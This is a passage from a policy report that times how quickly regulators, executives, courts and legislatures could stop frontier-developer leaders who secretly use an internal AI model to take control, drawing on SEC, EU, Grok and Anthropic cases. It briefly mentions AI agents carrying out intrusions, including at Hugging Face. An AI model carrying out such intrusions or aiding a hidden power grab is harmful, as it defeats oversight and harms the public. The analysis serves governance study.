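The engineer could also take the warning to a regulator on day 67, without waiting for a director to find a plaintiff. Regulators have their own lawyers and can compel a company to hand over documents. But an ordinary investigation takes months or years, and even an urgent European Commission order against Meta in 2026 took six months.

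### From a tip to a filed case

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is a good example because its inspector general has measured how fast it works. The SEC could investigate the executives if they had misled investors, even if their company was privately held. In fiscal 2025, for instance, it charged the founder of Nate, an AI start-up, with raising more than $42 million through false statements about the company's use of AI.

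The engineer's tip would be one of many. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year and filed 456 enforcement actions, according to its annual statement, which CLS Blue Sky Blog reprinted. A specific tip about a famous company would probably get attention sooner than most.

If SEC staff think a tip is promising, they open a preliminary inquiry to decide whether a full investigation is worth the resources. The SEC's manual has long given them a target of 60 days for this. At this stage they can only ask for documents, and they need a formal order of investigation to send subpoenas. In March 2025, the SEC's commissioners took back the power to approve these orders from the enforcement director, so staff now have to persuade the commissioners.

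Collecting documents then takes most of the time. A subpoena may set a deadline of two or three weeks, but the company's lawyers will negotiate over whose messages to search, which dates to cover and what is legally privileged, and then deliver the documents in batches. If the company refuses, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Staff usually read the documents before they question witnesses under oath, and the witnesses often mention other documents, which staff then have to demand. If the executives had acted through an AI model, the investigation would also involve the model's logs. These could run to hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic's did, and the SEC would not know how they were organised.

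AI may shorten this stage. In *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), WilmerHale expects the SEC's new analytics office to review documents faster and companies to face more frequent requests with shorter deadlines.

SEC staff who plan to recommend charges normally send the accused a Wells notice, which describes the likely charges and invites a reply. The enforcement director must approve the notice, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual*. Since February 2026, the accused have ordinarily had four weeks to reply, up from the two that were common before. Morgan Lewis' *US Securities and Exchange Commission Announces Important Revisions to Enforcement Manual* (2026) adds that a meeting with a senior official should follow within another four weeks. Together, these two steps can take 56 days, compared with the eight days the engineer has left.

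Finally, staff write a memo recommending action and the commissioners vote on it. After filing a case, the SEC still needs a court order or a settlement to stop the conduct.

### How long the whole process takes

The SEC's average time from opening an investigation to filing the first action fell from 24.1 months in fiscal 2016 to 22.8 in fiscal 2021, according to an inspector general's evaluation attached to *Written Testimony of Rebecca L. Sharek* (2023). In fiscal 2021, 54 percent of first actions came within two years. There does not seem to be a later official average. The SEC stopped reporting this average as an agency goal in October 2018. *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (ThinkAdvisor, 2019) put that year's average at 25 months, against a target of 20. The SEC's statement on fiscal 2025 still said that fraud cases often need two years or more.

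Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2019) notes that emergency cases, such as those against Ponzi schemes, lower the 22.8-month average, and that investigations of public companies took more than 36 months on average. An investigation of a frontier developer's leaders would probably be more like the public-company investigations. Even at 22.8 months, a case that the SEC opened on day 67 would reach a court around day 760.

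The SEC has also been filing fewer cases. It filed 583 actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Much of the fall followed a change of leadership. Huffman and Jindra's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* counted 312 actions in the first half of fiscal 2025, 144 in the second half and 92 in the first half of fiscal 2026, when a government shutdown closed much of the agency for six weeks. The fiscal 2026 total implies about 256 actions in the second half of that year. The pace has therefore partly recovered, though the SEC usually files more cases late in its fiscal year.

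With fewer cases, SEC staff might have more time for each, but the agency has also lost employees. In 2025, GAO, Congress's audit agency, interviewed 61 SEC employees, and 33 said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or expertise in a particular subject. Losing that expertise would hurt most in an unfamiliar investigation, such as one into the use of a frontier model.

A busy agency also neglects some cases more than others. *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that a backlog made the SEC less likely to investigate the accounting corrections that had cost shareholders most, apparently because those investigations took longer. The SEC still investigated corrections that matched a stated priority, such as revenue reporting. The engineer's case would be complicated and match no obvious priority, so it could easily have to wait.

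The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works in a similar way. It sends a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, and the company has up to 20 days to ask the agency to narrow or cancel it. The FTC's investigation of Facebook's privacy practices was fairly quick by these standards. The agency confirmed the investigation in March 2018 and announced a $5 billion settlement 16 months later, in July 2019.

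The attorneys general of California and Delaware took about ten months to review OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI announced a plan in late December 2024 and changed it in May 2025, after talks with both offices, so that the nonprofit would keep control. On 28 October 2025 both offices agreed not to oppose it. The delay did little harm, because OpenAI could not safely finish the conversion until both offices were satisfied. In the engineer's case, by contrast, the executives would be free to carry on until somebody stopped them.

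### The European Commission's urgent order against Meta

Regulators can act sooner through interim measures, as the European Commission did in a dispute over Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the system businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving Meta's own assistant as the only one available there. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) is the main source for the dates below.

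| Date | Step | Days since the policy change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta's ban takes effect for new AI providers | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation | 50 |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends formal objections | 117 |
| 2 March 2026 | Meta replies | 138 |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta replaces the ban with a fee | 140 |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission sends further objections | 182 |
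| 5 May 2026 | Oral hearing | 202 |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders interim measures | 237 |
| 16 June 2026 | Deadline to comply, after five working days | 244 |

This was quick by the Commission's standards. Its ordinary antitrust investigations last almost four years on average, according to a study cited in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). The Commission had used interim measures only once before under its current antitrust rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

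The legal test explains some of the delay. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission had to find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It therefore had to define a market, show that WhatsApp probably dominated it, and explain why preventing the damage could not wait for a final decision, and Meta had a right to respond on all of these points.

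Meta's change of policy in March delayed the Commission further. Officials had to work out whether the new fee was any better for rival assistants than the ban, and took six weeks to object that it was equivalent in practice. Executives under investigation could similarly withdraw one bylaw and propose another, perhaps in good faith, and the regulator would have to redo part of its analysis.

Italy's competition authority was much faster in the same dispute. It began proceedings for an interim order on 25 November 2025 and announced the order on 24 December, 29 days later. It had a head start because, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, it had been investigating Meta since July for putting Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. Kirkwood also attributes the speed to national authorities facing a lower legal threshold than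 the Commission. Brazil's authority also acted sooner, in January 2026, and backed its order with daily fines.

If a regulator opened proceedings on day 67 and matched the Italian pace, its order would come on day 96, three weeks after the executives finished. At the Commission's pace, measured from the opening of its investigation, the deadline to comply would fall on day 261. A regulator working at the Italian pace would be fast enough to act against leaders who needed six months to take control of the models, but only if it opened a case on the day it received the warning.

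That would be difficult, because the WhatsApp case was unusually easy to start. Meta published the policy, so nobody had to discover it, and rival AI companies had a commercial reason to complain and the money to do it well. In the engineer's case, the regulator would have one employee's account of something the executives were hiding.

A fast order can also fail in court. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* says the EU's General Court suspended the Commission's 2001 interim order against IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, within months. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* says this probably contributed to the Commission's reluctance to try again for almost two decades. Meta called the WhatsApp order "regulatory overreach", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta to challenge EU order requiring free WhatsApp access*, and appealed to the General Court in August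 2026.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its powers have been in force since August 2026, but it can use most of them only after an earlier step.

| Step | What normally comes first | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue with the provider | Nothing | Yes |
| Formal request for information | Usually a dialogue | Yes, from 24 August |
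| Evaluation of a model, with access to it | An information request that leaves gaps, or a suspected systemic risk | None |
| Request to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation that raises serious concern | None |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them | None |

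In its published guidance, the European Commission calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where they are not enough. The AI Office may also begin another dialogue with the provider, a "structured" one, before an evaluation or a request for measures, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Dialogue is a sensible way to treat a company that has misunderstood a rule, but it would tell executives who are hiding something what the officials suspect and give them time to react.

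Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, the AI Office can investigate and request measures before it opens formal proceedings. But nobody has yet seen how quickly it would order interim measures.

The EU's AI Office has so far mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety as well as copyright. On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

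In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said publicly that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the matter as questions to the two companies.

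OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, so the AI Office did not have to discover the incident itself. More than four months then passed without any publicly known order. The office was new and the companies were cooperating to some extent, so officials may have seen no need for one. Still, this case is the best available evidence of how the office handles a serious incident.

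### After a report in California or New York

American states have less power over a developer after they receive a report. SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a model, so California's Attorney General would need another law to stop the executives. The most likely choice is the state's older unfair-competition law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or fraudulent business practices.

New York's Attorney General has a stronger power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, and can ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in a business. If the Attorney General applied on the day the warning arrived, a judge could hear the case on day 72. But the Attorney General must already have evidence of fraud or illegality. The law might cover executives who had lied to investors or lenders about who controlled the company, but probably not those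 who had only drafted new voting rules in secret, at least until they broke some other law.

Government AI safety institutes have the most relevant technical knowledge but cannot give orders. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models through voluntary arrangements with developers. If an engineer reported the executives to one of them, an official might understand the problem within an hour but could only advise the engineer or warn an authority with legal powers. The institutes could still save a regulator weeks of verification if the regulator asked for their help.

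### The case for slowness

People under investigation have good reasons to want a slow process, because investigators are often wrong or can't prove they are right. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations, more than twice the number of actions it filed. Some of the people involved may have done something wrong, but if the SEC could have shut down each business when it started to investigate, it would have shut down many without ever bringing a case.

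The right to reply also improves the result. A company may know an innocent explanation that the regulator has missed, and officials who have read its best defence are less likely to lose in court. This was part of the SEC's reason for lengthening the Wells process. The evaluation attached to Sharek's testimony describes the same trade-off between making investigations complete, effective and fair and filing cases promptly.

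Fast powers are also easier to abuse for political purposes. The Pentagon announced the measures against Anthropic, which a judge later found illegal, in a single afternoon. The SEC's current leadership accuses its predecessors of pursuing headlines and rushing out cases before the January 2025 presidential inauguration, and it has dropped seven of their cryptocurrency cases. Whichever side is right, the agency's priorities changed after an election. If one official could halt a frontier model without a judge, a president could use that official against a developer who had criticised the government, and a well-connected chief executive might do the same against a rival.

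These arguments are weaker when the delay serves nobody. Some securities lawyers use the term "regulation by delay" for investigations that stay open long after the accused have responded, with neither charges nor an all-clear. *Thanks for the Transparency, Now About the Delay* (2026) calls such delays "often interminable". They harm innocent companies as well as the public. The arguments are also weaker against a short, reversible order, such as one requiring executives to keep their records for two weeks, than against a fine or a ban. But the Commission gave Meta two rounds of objections and a hearing before making even a temporary order.

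### Emergency asset freezes

The SEC and the FTC take two years over an ordinary case but can act within days when someone is about to move stolen money. They can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order that freezes a suspect's assets, often without warning the suspect. Courts have generally let the SEC obtain a freeze with less proof than a private applicant would need.

In February 2013, traders bought options on shares in the food company Heinz the day before it announced that it was being taken over. The announcement sent the share price up, and the next day the SEC had the trading account frozen, before it knew who the traders were. It took two days to get from the improper trades to a freeze that worked. A regulator that acted as quickly after the engineer's warning would stop the executives on day 69.

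The freeze worked because people outside the suspects' control already had the evidence. The trades appeared in market records, their timing was suspicious in itself, and a financial firm held the money. That firm had no reason to risk its business for an anonymous customer, so it could be expected to obey. A mistaken freeze would have been unpleasant for the customer, but a judge could have lifted it later with the money intact.

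Misuse of a model differs in nearly all of these respects. The company holds the logs, and the executives may decide who sees them. A request to compare voting rules does not look suspicious in itself, whereas a very large bet placed the day before a takeover does. The people who could cut off access are mostly employees who answer to the executives. An order to switch off the whole model might interrupt the work of thousands of innocent users. If the order covered only the executives' accounts, they could ask a subordinate to use the model for them. The executives would also keep any plans and documents the model had already produced.

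Freezing the executives' own money would do little, since they can go on using the company's computers without it. A freeze would help more if they were paying outsiders or buying shares to gain votes. The cloud provider that runs the model is the nearest equivalent to the bank in an asset freeze. It is outside the executives' control and could cut off access quickly, but it may not be able to tell which of the company's work is improper. Some developers also run their models in their own data centres.

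## Which authorities stop companies within days, and what lets them?

A judge must approve an asset freeze, but some officials can stop a company first and hear its objections afterwards. They have used that power against a bank, an aircraft maker, a robotaxi company and OpenAI.

| Case | Triggering event | Stop | Days between | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Run by depositors, 9 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 | 1 | California's bank regulator may take possession of an insolvent or unsafe bank |
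| Boeing 737 MAX | Crash in Ethiopia, 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 | 3 | The US aviation regulator may issue emergency orders without notice |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Leak of users' data, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | EU data protection authorities may limit or ban the processing of personal data |
| Cruise robotaxis | Injury to a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | California's motor vehicle department may suspend a permit at once if there is an unreasonable risk to public safety |

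### What the four authorities already had

Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many technology start-ups, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales on Wednesday 8 March 2023. The next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and by the close of business the bank was about $958 million short of cash. California's regulator seized it on Friday morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as receiver.

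When a bank fails, a receiver takes over the powers of its shareholders, directors and officers. The chief executive therefore lost control of the whole bank in a morning, while ordinary staff stayed on to run it. The engineer needs a very similar arrangement, but no law provides one for AI developers.

The regulators could act that quickly because bank examiners routinely see a bank's books, but that access had not led them to act early. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

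The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was also slow to use a power it already had. After a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA let the aircraft fly for another 135 days. A second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the death toll to 346. China grounded the MAX within a day and the EU's regulator within two, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggesting that the two crashes were similar.

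The problem in the Cruise case was the evidence the company gave the regulator. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging them about 20 feet. The motor vehicle department said that Cruise showed it only the first part of the video the day after the crash, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later. Cruise disputed the department's account, though it later admitted filing a false report with the federal road safety regulator. Cruise could hardly have kept operating in secret after the suspension, because people can see when a car has no driver.

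Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI without having inspectors at the company or a permit it could withdraw. It relied on public facts, including the leak and the lack of any age check, and its president signed the order under an urgent procedure. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. The authority then set conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, although the full investigation lasted until December 2024.

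The engineer's warning arrives with eight days left. A regulator that moved as fast as the bank seizure would stop the executives on day 68. At the FAA's pace it would stop them on day 70, and at the Italian pace on day 77, two days too late. But these response times are all counted from an obvious event, and the engineer has no such event to point to.

### Grok, fast and slow

In January 2026, several governments faced the same misconduct. Some took days to deal with it, and others took most of a year. Users had found that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers inside his social network X, would undress people in real photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users made and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

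Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but the replies relied largely on users to report bad images, according to MARKETECH APAC's *Malaysia orders temporary restriction on Grok AI over content safeguard concerns*. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia's decision was political as well as regulatory, because the communications minister ordered the restriction after reading the regulator's report (Bernama, *Obscene Content*, 2026).

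Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia had finished an investigation. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the authorities presented their restrictions as conditional and corrective, which made them easy to end. Malaysia restored access on 23 January (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026), after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access under supervision on 1 February, after X promised to comply better with Indonesian law (Reuters, *Indonesia lets Elon Musk’s Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026).

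Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, started just as quickly. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. The timetables then diverged because Ofcom cannot block a site itself. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says it can ask a court to order a block in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. Before Ofcom finds a breach, it must give the company its provisional findings and a full opportunity to answer them.

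Ofcom also had less authority over Grok, the chatbot, than over X, the social network. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the investigation did not cover xAI, and that the law limited Ofcom's ability to investigate illegal images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom tested X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March. In October it dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom told X that some age-restricted pornography was open to unverified accounts, and X fixed the problem immediately.

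California's Attorney General announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist demand to xAI* says the letter gave the company until 20 January to confirm that it had stopped. Such a letter is a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit, and xAI could have ignored it until a judge ruled.

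The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In a press release reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission warned of interim measures if X did not make meaningful adjustments.

| Authority | First action | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | Access restored on 1 February | 22 days |
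| Malaysia | Block, 11 January | Access restored on 23 January | 12 days |
| Britain | Investigation, 12 January | Narrowed on 14 October, no decision apparent by early December | More than 10 months |
| California | Investigation, 14 January | Letter on 16 January, no final outcome apparent by early December | More than 10 months |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Still undecided on 3 December | More than 10 months |

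Virginia and Oregon acted even later. Their attorneys general had sued X and SpaceX by 23 November, ten months after the uproar, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) reports that xAI restricted Grok's image editing for all users late on 14 January. This was four days after Indonesia's block, but the two blocks don't fully explain the change. Britain and California had already opened investigations by then, and xAI had already limited Grok's image tools to paying users. The 14 January restriction also gave the slower authorities less reason to hurry. The Commission had threatened interim measures only if X failed to adjust, and X had adjusted twelve days before the Commission's investigation began.

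A block also affects only users inside the country that imposes it. Indonesia could keep people in Indonesia from using Grok, but it couldn't stop someone in another country from using it on an Indonesian's photograph, or xAI's own staff from using the model in their offices.

### What a president can do in an afternoon

The national executive can act faster than any regulator. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models by 5 p.m. on 27 February or be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump posted the order to stop using its technology at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and Hegseth posted his own statement a little over an hour later.

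Officials didn't need to investigate, because Anthropic had published its refusal. Neither post cited a statute, but the formal letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March relied on two separate procurement laws. Officials had previously used one against foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei, and Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) says using it against an American company appears unprecedented.

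The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic's injunction in March, finding the measures probably unlawful both for punishing speech and on procedural grounds. Hegseth's department had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and had not properly considered less intrusive measures, which Congress required it to do. The FAA also gave Boeing no hearing in advance, but Congress had explicitly allowed it to act without notice in an emergency, a power Hegseth's department did not have.

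The other procurement law has worked better for the government. Companies have 60 days to file a challenge under it, and challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). On 8 April that court refused to pause the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The court sided with the government on 25 September, ABC News reported. A fast executive measure can evidently last if officials act under a statute that makes judges reluctant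 to second-guess them.

The executive branch can therefore act against a frontier developer within a day. But this action would not help the engineer, because the directive did not switch off a model or take away any company executive's access to one. It told agencies to stop buying Anthropic's products, and gave the military six months to do so. Hegseth had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply, but the purpose was to compel Anthropic to provide its models without restrictions.

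Under American export rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without public consultation or an advance hearing. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and the company warned of accounting charges of up to $5.5 billion.

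In principle, a letter like this could stop a developer from sending a model's weights abroad, or from sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals working in its American offices. That would help if the executives planned to move a copy out of the country. The letter would not affect an American executive using the model in an American data centre.

An official who believed the engineer might do better to call a federal prosecutor. Agents can get a search warrant within hours and seize computers the same day, but they need probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime, and drafting a bylaw in secret isn't a crime.

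### The conditions for a fast stop

The successful stops had some or all of five advantages. Frontier developers can be tested against each.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-first power | The FAA could ground aircraft without notice | Weak. The EU's interim measures come closest, and may not cover internal models |
| Inspectors or data already in place | Examiners knew the bank's finances | Mostly missing. Officials depend on reports that developers write |
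| An observable trigger | A crash, a bank run, images on a public network | Missing when leaders misuse a model privately |
| A ready legal instrument | Italy could apply a ban that data protection law already contained | Partial. Laws on fraud and duty to shareholders might fit |
| A permit or access point | Cruise needed permits, and Grok needed local internet providers | Missing for an internal model, except perhaps its computing power |

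Authorities did not need all five. Italy and Malaysia managed without inspectors because the harm was public and regulators could check it from their own offices. Where the harm is hidden, regulators would need inspectors or automatic access to data to find it. Bank supervision partly works this way, though the unresolved warnings at Silicon Valley Bank suggest that officials who have the data may still wait for a crisis.

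As a trigger for action, the engineer's warning would be very useful because it would tell officials where to look, but they could not confirm it without the company's records. In the Cruise case, the motor vehicle department took ten days to learn about the dragging because it had relied on what the company showed it, and it found out only because a second agency had the full video. In the engineer's case, the equivalent of that video would be a copy of the model's access logs that the executives can't edit, held by a cloud provider or an outside auditor.

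A ready legal instrument also matters because officials without one tend to borrow a law written for something else and then spend their time defending the choice. The department that designated Anthropic borrowed two laws, and six months later it was still defending its use of one of them in court. The FAA's lawyers didn't have to defend their choice of law because they applied an aviation emergency law to an aircraft.

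### What is the permit for a model nobody else can use?

Cruise had to stop because it needed the state's permission to put driverless cars on the road. A company needs no comparable permission to run a model for its own staff. Even if a law required a licence to release a frontier model, executives who only wanted to use one internally would not need the licence, and authorities would need some other power to stop them.

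The government could quickly withdraw the approvals a company needs for government work. Anthropic, for example, held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and an authorisation to handle sensitive government data. Withdrawing such approvals would only stop officials from using the company's models, and its executives would still have access to them.

Data centres also need local permits, for instance for backup generators. A state agency could threaten to withdraw one, but an air-quality official who did this to settle a fight over control of a company would be using the power for a purpose the legislature never gave it, and a judge would probably recognise that. The state where a company is incorporated has a more relevant power. Delaware's Attorney General, for example, can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abuse, but this would take far too long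 and would threaten the entire company to reach a few of its leaders.

Computing power is the nearest equivalent, because a frontier model needs a great deal of it to run and an identifiable party controls the supply. When a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider is in roughly the same position as the internet providers in Malaysia. But the Malaysian regulator already had authority to order a block, while no American regulator has a general power to make a cloud provider suspend one customer's internal model. A provider that did so voluntarily would risk a lawsuit from one of its largest customers.

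Unless a legislature creates a permit for internal use, as some proposals would, an official has to choose between cutting off the whole model, which would also affect innocent users, and restricting only the executives' accounts, which would depend on staff who answer to those executives.

### When the fastest official is a friend or an enemy

All of this assumes that the official who receives the warning will judge it on its merits. There is good reason to doubt that, because the leaders of a frontier developer, unlike most people accused of wrongdoing, can phone the president. Boeing's chief executive did so on 12 March 2019, while other countries were grounding the 737 MAX, and argued that the plane was safe. The call gained Boeing very little time, if any, since President Trump announced the grounding the next day.

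The Grok case also has a political side. The United States government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine that the European Commission imposed on X in a separate case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce their platform law less. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) notes that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued in November, are both Democrats. None of this proves that anyone acted in bad faith, but it means the accused can call almost any action partisan and will sometimes be right.

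Anthropic had the opposite problem, a hostile executive branch. If the accused leaders had criticised the president, the government might act on the engineer's warning immediately and go well beyond what the evidence supported.

In the engineer's case, an official who is friendly to the company's leaders is a greater danger than one who stops the company without justification, because courts are much better at correcting action than inaction. A company that is stopped unjustifiably has the standing, money and lawyers to sue, and Anthropic had an injunction in effect within 24 days of suing. If an agency does nothing, there may be no one with standing to sue. Since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, American judges have also presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Leaders seeking influence over the state would start with the officials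 who could stop them fastest.

Having several independent authorities helps because one can act when another doesn't. China and the EU banned the 737 MAX from their airspace while the FAA hesitated, and Indonesia blocked Grok without needing Washington's approval. This protection depends on the product being used abroad. If an American company uses a model only internally, foreign regulators have no users in their countries to cut off, so stopping the company depends on authorities with power over its offices, data centres and staff.

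In the United States, that leaves federal officials, the states and the courts. The engineer could warn a federal agency and a state attorney general from the other party on the same day, so that neither could suppress the accusation unnoticed. But each additional recipient makes it more likely that the executives will hear of the warning before anyone acts on it.

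## Could a legislature act in time?

A legislator who hears from the engineer can question the executives in public but cannot order them to stop. The legislature normally has to pass a law to do that, and recent AI laws took effect from eight months to more than three years after they were proposed.

### How long AI laws have taken

| Law | First proposed | Approved | In force | Days from proposal to force |
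|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 359 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025, final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 645 |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | 19 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 250 |

Legislative rules account for some of this time. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that SB 53 was introduced on 7 January and that legislators could not act on it until 7 February. That wait alone is longer than the eight days the engineer has left, although a three-quarters vote can waive it. The bill later sat in a queue for costly proposals for a month in spring and again for nine days in August. In September, the legislature suspended several of its rules and finished within days.

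SB 53 was also a second attempt. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* (2025), the effort began in February 2024 with a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year. California therefore took about 20 months to get a signed law. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

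Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1. The bill then took 180 days to reach the governor, according to the history in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that the governor signed it on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. The version first passed let the Attorney General seek court orders to stop violations, as well as penalties of up to $30 million. The section on violations in the final text, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, provides only for penalties, of up to $3 million. In both New York and California, the compromise that produced a law removed the power that would have been most useful to the engineer.

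The European Union took much longer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that more than three years passed between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, and the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for another two years. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, so legislators had to add them while the technology was changing.

The EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties much faster than it had created them, but the fast-tracked change still took eight months, even with a fixed deadline and an agreed aim. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says legislators separated the postponement from a larger package and fast-tracked it because the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They finished six days before that date. The duties now start in December 2027 for most stand-alone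 systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products.

### Laws passed in an emergency

Legislatures can move much faster after a shock. Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration sent Congress a draft of what became the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. President Bush signed the final bill on 26 October, 37 days after Congress received the draft and three days after the final bill was formally introduced.

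Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury proposed it. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan asking for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply the same day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House accepted it on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours. The law had little practical effect for another 25 days, until the Treasury made its first investments in banks on 28 October.

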